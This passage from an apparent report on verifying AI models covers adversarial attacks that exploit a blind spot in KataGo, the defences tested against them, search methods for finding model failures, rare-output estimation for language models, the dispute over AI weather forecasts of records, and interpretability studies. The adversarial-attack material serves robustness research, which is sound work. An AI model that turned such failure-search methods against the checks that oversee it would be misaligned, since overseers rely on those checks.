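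The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it. Its plan needs little calculation, and giving it more than 600 search steps per move did not help, so people can copy the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy the strategy too.

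### What beating everyone else shows

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Beating every human and every older program is therefore evidence of a program's strength only in the kinds of games those opponents play.

Comparing KataGo with older programs might not have exposed the weakness, because those programs share it. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since beaten both programs with the ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weakness.

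KataGo is still unlikely to lose an ordinary game, because the positions that expose the failure are rare in normal play. But an opponent who knows about the failure can reach them in most games. No adversary chooses the weather to make a forecasting model fail, so the Go result is weaker evidence about forecasts. It does show that a model with excellent average performance can have a large, simple failure that nobody has noticed.

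### Defences, and Go in 2026

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the training games from positions containing the ring. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

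The first two defences worked well against the adversaries used to develop them. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the new adversaries won when the defended program used 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
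| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries still used a ring, with variations that a human would find easy to handle. Another adversary used a trap without a ring and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 search steps. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine learned this trap too.

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 search steps, but 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

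In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin began with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. So KataGo is still stronger than the best human in ordinary play.

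A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be stupid, even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit Pelrine's results but are not a test. Tseng and colleagues tested no version newer than May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current versions.

### How to search for failures

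The flipping program in the first example is a hill climb, which repeatedly makes small changes that increase the error. If the inputs are numbers and the tester has the model's weights, a gradient search can calculate which small change increases the error fastest. An evolutionary search needs only the model's outputs. It keeps the inputs with the largest errors, alters them at random, and repeats. Training an adversary suits problems like Go, where a failure depends on a long series of choices.

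Every search needs a way to measure the error on each input it tries. In Go, the rules determine who won. For matrix completion, the tester can vary the factors *U* and *V* instead of the visible entries, and so always knows the full matrix. For a network that solves equations, the tester can search for inputs that produce a large residual.

A single confirmed failure proves that the model fails on at least one input, but it does not show how large the failure region is or how often ordinary inputs fall in it.

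A search that finds nothing proves even less, because it may have got stuck. In three of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the new adversary did poorly against the program it was trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all three of those programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier searches had got stuck. Without the final adversary, their poor results could have been mistaken for evidence that the defence had worked.

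To show that no failures exist, a tester needs a coverage argument, a reason why the checked inputs account for all the others. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has one because 13 tests cover every possible pattern, and network verifiers have one because their cases together include every allowed input. If independent random tests find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of a failing input, but it does not show that none exist. A directed search that finds nothing supports neither conclusion, however long it runs.

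### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Importance sampling turns a directed search into an estimate of probability. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *q* that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If *p* is the original distribution, the failure probability is the average, over inputs drawn from *q*, of

(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × [1 if the model fails on *x*, otherwise 0].

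For the model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, the tester could make each input "yes" 90% of the time. About 122 of 1,000 tests would then fail, each with a weight of (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 7.8 in a million. The estimated failure rate is 0.122 times this weight, or about one in a million, which matches the true rate. The typical error is about 9%. Ordinary random testing would need around 145 million tests to be as precise.

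The method can badly underestimate the probability of failure if *q* rarely produces some of the inputs on which the model fails. Suppose the model also fails when all 20 inputs are "no", which doubles the true probability. The tester's new distribution produces that input about once in 10^20 tests, so the estimate would almost certainly be half the correct value, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

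*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers to a given question. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events. They gave small transformers random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) and asked how often each would predict a particular token next. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

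One kind of importance sampling adjusts the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter. Two other methods estimate the probability of a rare event without finding an example of it. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then extends the curve to rare values. The other splits the network's internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,000 real states provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

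The table shows the average loss for each method, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
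| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. The scores also overstate every method's accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real user would not have these probabilities. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, while recombining internal states gave estimates that were too high.

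Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with probability one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined states, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. They suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates.

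Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for examples because some searches are infeasible. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of one in 2^256 for the probability that a random input produces it.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the probabilities of rare events from a network's weights alone. Their relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computing. However, the networks had random weights, and the method does not yet work well on trained ones.

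### Longer and larger inputs

Users often give a model larger problems than the ones in its tests, and small errors then accumulate. If an addition model gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 99% of ten-digit answers right, 90% of 100-digit answers, and 37% of 1,000-digit answers.

A model may also have learned a method that works only for short inputs. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on numbers of up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers. But success on the longer sums varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples, so good results on short sums are weak evidence about long ones.

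Group size may also be part of KataGo's problem. Its developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned to judge a group's safety locally, which fails for larger groups. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version used a bigger ring than the original adversary did. But the transformer program also misjudged rings, even on a small 11 by 11 board, so neither convolution nor a large board is necessary for the failure. Learned weather models face a related test in predicting record-breaking extremes.

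### Models that decline to answer

A model can avoid some failures by declining to answer, as the specialised SAT solvers do when they return "unknown" for an unfamiliar formula. This shrinks the failure region only if the model declines inputs it would have failed on. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs. If it declines 1,000 inputs at random, it will avoid about ten failures, and its failure rate on the rest will still be about 1%. If the 1,000 declined inputs instead include 90 of the failures, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

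The easiest rule, declining whenever the model's own confidence is low, would not have worked for KataGo. In the games it lost to the ring, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A rule that handed the game to a human when the estimate fell below 90% would usually have acted too late.

A separate test for the failure can work much better when someone already knows what causes it. The sorting model fails on lists with repeated values, for example, so those lists can go to merge sort instead. KataGo's rings would be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found a few signals inside the network that changed sharply when they broke a ring by changing one stone, so a detector might be able to use them. An opponent could then look for rings that the detector misses, just as the later adversaries found variations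 that the retrained versions of KataGo could not handle.

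## Weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes: a disputed failure

Failures in weather forecasting are less clear-cut than KataGo's loss to the ring, which nobody disputes. In April 2026, researchers reported that leading AI weather models do worse than a physics-based model when the weather breaks records. By October, three new studies had questioned what that result means, including one co-written by the April study's lead author.

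### How the two kinds of model forecast

A physics-based weather model numerically solves the equations of physics over cells of the atmosphere. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses cells about 9 km wide and forecasts up to ten days ahead.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now (Christensen, Barker et al., 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*). It then uses its own output as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip. Its developers trained it to minimize squared error on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, also learned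 from ERA5.

Both kinds of model start from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines measurements with a recent physics-based forecast. ERA5 is a long series of such estimates, so these AI models still depend on a physics-based model for their training data.

HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. Because small errors in the starting state grow quickly, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts, called members, from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 members exceed 40 degrees, the forecast probability of exceeding 40 degrees is 30%. Newer AI models, such as Google's WeatherNext 2, also produce ensembles.

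### The April study

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month. A heat record is a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for that cell and month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can account for many heat records because neighbouring cells count separately.

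Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every lead time, especially short ones. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too mild when records occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. The results for 2018 were similar.

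Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Erich Fischer told Tandon that the study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, 2026).

Choosing test cases by their outcome can mislead, so the researchers also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. In another check, they varied how extreme a forecast had to be to count as a record warning. HRES gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught.

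### Why record days can mislead

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean, 39, which gives an average squared error of 9. Always forecasting 42 gives an average of 18, because the forecast is 6 degrees too high whenever the temperature is 36. But a test limited to record days leaves those days out. On that test, the 42-degree forecast is exactly right every time, while the mean forecast is always 3 degrees too low and never predicts a record.

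Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named this problem and demonstrated it with simulated data. Adding a constant 2.5 to the best possible forecast of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 raised the average error from 0.64 to 2.51, but lowered the error on the highest 5% of outcomes from 1.35 to 1.16.

HRES does not exaggerate like this, but a realistic single forecast can also benefit from the selection. Suppose that 10 days in 100 reach 40 degrees, the other 90 reach 30, and the record is 38. A physics-based model forecasts 40 on ten days and is right on five. To minimize squared error, someone who knew only these forecasts would predict 35 when the model forecasts 40, and about 30.6 otherwise.

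| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Mean forecast from the same information | 2.7 | 7.6 |

The mean forecast is better than the other forecast overall but worse on record days, although both contain the same information. It also never goes above 35, which could look like a cap.

Selecting only record-breaking outcomes can even make the error grow with the margin of the record. If 38, 40, 42 and 44 degrees are equally likely, the best mean forecast is 41. On average, it is 1 degree too low for outcomes above 39, 2 degrees for those above 41, and 3 degrees for those above 43. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, proved that, for an ideal mean forecast, raising the threshold can only increase this shortfall or leave it unchanged. A model with a cap would show the same pattern,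 so growing errors alone can't establish whether a model has one.

### Scores that count every day

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty by reporting probabilities they do not believe. One proper rule is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. In the first example, forecasting the honest probability of a record, 50%, gives a penalty of 0.25 every day. Forecasting 100% gives a penalty of 0 on record days and 1 on other days, which averages 0.5.

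The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature threshold. A version for extremes counts only thresholds above the record. It still includes days when no record is broken, so it also penalizes false alarms.

A model can score well without its probabilities being calibrated. If a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of a record on many occasions, a record should follow on about 10% of them. Calibration in the tail means that this holds for extreme events and that their predicted severity is also right on average.

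### AI ensembles and record heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. It also tests a post-processed version of the physics ensemble. Weather services routinely use post-processing, which corrects an ensemble's average and spread using past errors.

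| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Brier score improvement over raw physics | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics, post-processed | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column covers all lead times, and the others are for three days ahead. The first column has the most striking numbers, but it includes only record days, so an ensemble that exaggerated would do well on it. The post-processed ensemble matches the AI models in that column while forecasting about 39% more records than occur. The other two columns include every day, and the AI ensembles do best on both.

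Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing HRES with a model trained to forecast the mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality. They do not rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating, but they found that these two AI ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 at least as well as the physics ensemble did.

### Far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on a coarser grid for the same year. They moved the threshold further and further past the old record, measuring the distance in units of how much that month's extreme usually varies from year to year.

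For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' CRPS was 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's above the old record, and 55% to 62% better above a threshold two units higher. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so much of the AI advantage came from smaller penalties on days when it didn't occur. On the 28 cases when it did, WeatherNext 2's full CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it is weak evidence that a model will predict extreme heat when it comes.

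For wind, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble two days ahead with the threshold set at the old record, but only one did ten days ahead with the threshold two units above that record.

### When the reference changes the ranking

Every score also depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 and the HRES analysis, the starting state of each HRES forecast, are both estimates, and they often show different records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, with only 317,268 in common. When they scored forecasts against ERA5 instead of the HRES analysis used for their main results, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead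 times. The AI ensembles again did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Both estimates also use these measurements, so the stations are not a fully independent check.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single-forecast models from the April study. This table shows the models' typical errors two days ahead on ERA5's heat records (in degrees) and wind records (in metres per second) for 2020. The columns differ only in the reference used to measure the errors.

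| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES analysis | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against its own analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis. In this table, that would mean comparing 0.87 for HRES with at least 1.42 for the AI models.

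The mixed references do not explain the whole April result. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for live forecasting, using the HRES analysis as the reference for every model. HRES still outperformed both, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned their version on data that included the test year. However, this reference may favour HRES, which helps to produce it.

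The result of Zhang and colleagues' check on jointly forecast records also depends on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for heat, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 but larger errors against HRES's own analysis. HRES's advantage on observed wind records is more robust, since it appears with both references. But on wind records that both HRES and the AI models forecast, the AI models did better against ERA5.

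Neither ERA5 nor the HRES analysis is always right. Christensen and colleagues found that on about 7% of mornings, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were about 5 degrees colder than ERA5. But ECMWF's own short forecasts agreed with GraphCast's, and temperatures higher in the atmosphere showed no matching jump. The researchers traced the problem to ERA5, which was comparing some weather-station reports with a forecast for a different time of day. The HRES analysis contains the same error, so using it as the reference instead would not have exposed the problem.

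### Misses and false alarms

Zhongwei Zhang, lead author of the April study, also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares HRES with three AI models on records from 2022, using the HRES analysis as the reference for all four. HRES generally had the lowest squared error on record days alone. With a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did much worse than every AI model at longer lead times.

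The reason is that the models make different kinds of mistakes. HRES missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, but 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. For every 100 heat records, HRES had 47 misses and 99 false alarms, while Aurora had 73 misses and 11 false alarms. If the forecasts are used as issued, HRES is therefore the better choice when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

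Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were. Like the two forecasts in the 100-day example, the four models contained roughly the same information about records and differed mainly in calibration. In an earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues converted each single forecast into probabilities based on what followed similar forecasts. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. But they fitted the conversion to the test data, so the result shows the forecasts' potential rather than what a user would have achieved at the time.

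The weighted squared error is not neutral either, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss and arguably favours models trained on squared error. It is still an open question whether a fair score exists for single forecasts of extremes.

### What the dispute settles and leaves open

A single forecast from one of the AI models in the April study is likely to be too mild when a record is broken. But AI models can forecast at least some records, since WeatherNext 2 gave well-calibrated probabilities for record heat in 2022.

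It is still unclear how much of the mildness comes from forecasting the mean and how much from failing to extrapolate. Grouping days by forecast instead of outcome could help separate the two. If a model forecasts the mean correctly, the days it forecasts at 39 degrees will average 39. If it cannot extrapolate past a cap, the days with its highest forecasts will turn out hotter than predicted.

A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation, because the model may have seen similar weather elsewhere. A changed climate is a harder test. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) reports that AI models of the atmosphere gave very different and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raised ocean temperatures uniformly.

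The results for heat a few days ahead may not apply to other forecasts. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. Most underestimated peak heat, and the physics-based model predicted a larger share of extreme heat than any of them. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that the University at Albany tested a Google model on 385 tropical cyclones. The model beat the US government's official hurricane models from one to five days ahead, but it tended to underestimate the storms' peak intensity, and its range of forecasts was too narrow. The April study left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions.

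Even if a weakness on records were confirmed, an overseer could not use it to identify the forecasts likely to fail, because nobody knows at forecast time which inputs will lead to a record. But an overseer can check in advance how often a model's past warnings came true. In a test by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 71% of Aurora's heat-record forecasts came true, compared with 35% of HRES's.

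## Recovering the algorithm from the weights

The methods described so far check what a model does but not how it does it. A textbook algorithm has steps that a person can follow, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such steps from a trained network. They look for features, which are internal quantities with a recognisable meaning, and change them to see how the output responds. Then they propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it.

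### Addition on a circle

The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

They found that the network represents each number by its position on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, going from one number to the next takes *k*/113 of a full turn. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues proposed that it combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, then gives every possible answer *c* the score

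Σ_k cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

and picks the highest. Each cosine is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other. A single frequency would leave almost no margin, since the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

To test this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others improved them. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

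The network fitted its training pairs early on but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure the five frequencies separately and see the circular method forming from about pass 1,400, which the test scores did not show.

Running this network on all 12,769 pairs is enough to verify it, even without the explanation. An explanation would be more useful for a network with too many inputs to test.

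### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn different algorithms for this task. They called the method described above the clock because it adds angles. A second transformer, with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, seemed to average the two points instead. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

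This method has trouble with opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to 33%. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

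In later work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one general scheme rather than different algorithms. If similar networks did learn different algorithms, explaining one would be little help with the next. The scheme is related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

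Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together and found the pizza's averaged points in the supposed clock network too. They conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Nearly three years after the original explanation passed its tests, researchers agree on the circles and the final scores but not on how the networks get from one to the other.

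Researchers can also fail to find an algorithm because they looked at the network in the wrong way. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents on circles.

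### A numerical method from a transformer

Lutz and colleagues went further and extracted a rule that people can use without the network. Their transformers fill in the missing block *D* of a matrix whose other blocks are *A* (top left), *B* (below *A*) and *C* (to the right of *A*). Because the matrix has the same rank as *A*, each column of *C* is a combination of *A*'s columns, and the matching column of *D* is the same combination of *B*'s columns.

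These transformers are simpler than usual because their attention uses only multiplication and addition. The researchers removed attention heads until each layer had one, then grouped similar weights and dropped small ones. What remained was almost entirely determined by three numbers per layer, and each layer carried out the same update:

- *A* ← *A* − ηρ*AA*ᵀ*A*
- *B* ← *B* − ηρ*BA*ᵀ*A*
- *C* ← *C* − γρ*AA*ᵀ*C*
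- *D* ← *D* + γρ*BA*ᵀ*C*

Here η and γ are constants, and ρ adjusts for the size of *A*. (The published rule has a minus sign in the last line, which reverses the sign of the answer.) The last two lines subtract a combination of *A*'s columns from *C* and add the same combination of *B*'s columns to *D*. Once *C* is zero, *D* is complete. The first two lines change *A* and *B* together, which keeps them matched and makes later steps more effective.

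If each block is a single number, with *A* = 2, *B* = 6 and *C* = 1, then *D* should be 3. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1/4, one update reduces *C* to 0 and raises *D* from 0 to 3.

This is close to a textbook explanation, since a reader can see why the rule works. Lutz and colleagues also proved that it converges quickly, but their proof uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, whereas the network learned values near 1 and 1.9. In the one-number example, those values would raise *D* to 5.7 and reduce *A* and *B* to 0, so later updates could not correct the mistake. The proof therefore applies to the extracted method but not to the network. Their intermediate results also differ slightly, typically by about 0.02 per entry.

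The rule helps predict where the network will fail. The trained weights fix ρ in each layer to suit the largest matrices in training. Multiplying every entry of a matrix by ten should multiply the answer by ten, but it makes ρ*AA*ᵀ 100 times larger, so the updates would overshoot. An overseer who knew the rule could rescale large matrices before giving them to the network.

The matrix completion network discussed earlier is harder to analyse, because its missing entries are scattered and its layers contain more complicated operations.

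### A transformer that tries every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that classifies 2-SAT formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each formula had ten clauses of two literals each and up to five variables. The transformer classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

The first layer collects the two literals of each clause. In the second, 34 neurons respond to whether particular assignments satisfy the formula, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any one of them is strongly active. The network therefore tries all 32 possible assignments of the five variables instead of using one of the fast textbook algorithms for 2-SAT. With 20 variables, this method would need to cover over a million assignments, so the network's success with five is no reason to expect it to work on larger formulas.

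Palumbo and colleagues also proposed two tests for such explanations. One checks whether the explanation predicts the network's internal state after each stage. The other replaces that state with the explanation's version and checks whether the network's answer changes. The researchers apply both tests to single stages and to all the stages up to a given point, because small errors can add up.

The first stage passed the prediction test on all 80,000 test formulas, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.004% on its error rate. For the second stage, which was harder, the researchers described the neurons in two ways, with decision trees and with simpler rules that list the assignments each neuron responds to. The trees mispredicted the neurons' state on at most 18% of formulas, and the simple rules on at most 31%. Yet replacing the neurons with the simple rules changed the network's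 answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. An explanation can therefore reproduce a network's answers well while describing its internal state badly.

The same tests show that the explanation of modular addition is weakest at the disputed middle step. The explanation of that step matched the network perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated internal states as equal if those states led to the same answer, but it failed when they compared the states' actual values, rounded to one decimal place.

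These tests also rely on samples. The best explanation of the 2-SAT network may disagree with it on 0.3% of formulas, which is more than the network's error rate of 0.24%, so running the network on labelled formulas measures its accuracy better.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also be accurate without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

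Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further to predict forces, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

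This experiment tests how the model adapts to a new task, so it gives only indirect evidence about how the model predicts orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals and attributed part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated code, so the model had to learn from examples which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly.

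Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. When a transformer was given 100 past positions, a linear formula could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the transformer's internal state almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only two positions, the reverse was true. The first kind of model seems to fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, and the second to calculate a force, as Newton did.

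The ellipse-fitting model made better predictions because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. Fitting an ellipse is a sound method for one planet orbiting one star, but it would fail if a second star passed nearby. A model that had learned how forces work might still predict the orbit correctly. The ellipse-fitting model can predict simple orbits well without Newton's law, but the lack of that law affects how far an overseer should trust it in new situations. The evidence is also limited, because being able to read a quantity from a network's internal state does not prove that the network uses it.

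### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation counts as verification only if something checkable follows from it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is long.

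The networks use a single attention head, which gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. When an 18 and a 20 appear together, the 20 gets about 12 times the weight of the 18, so it dominates the result.

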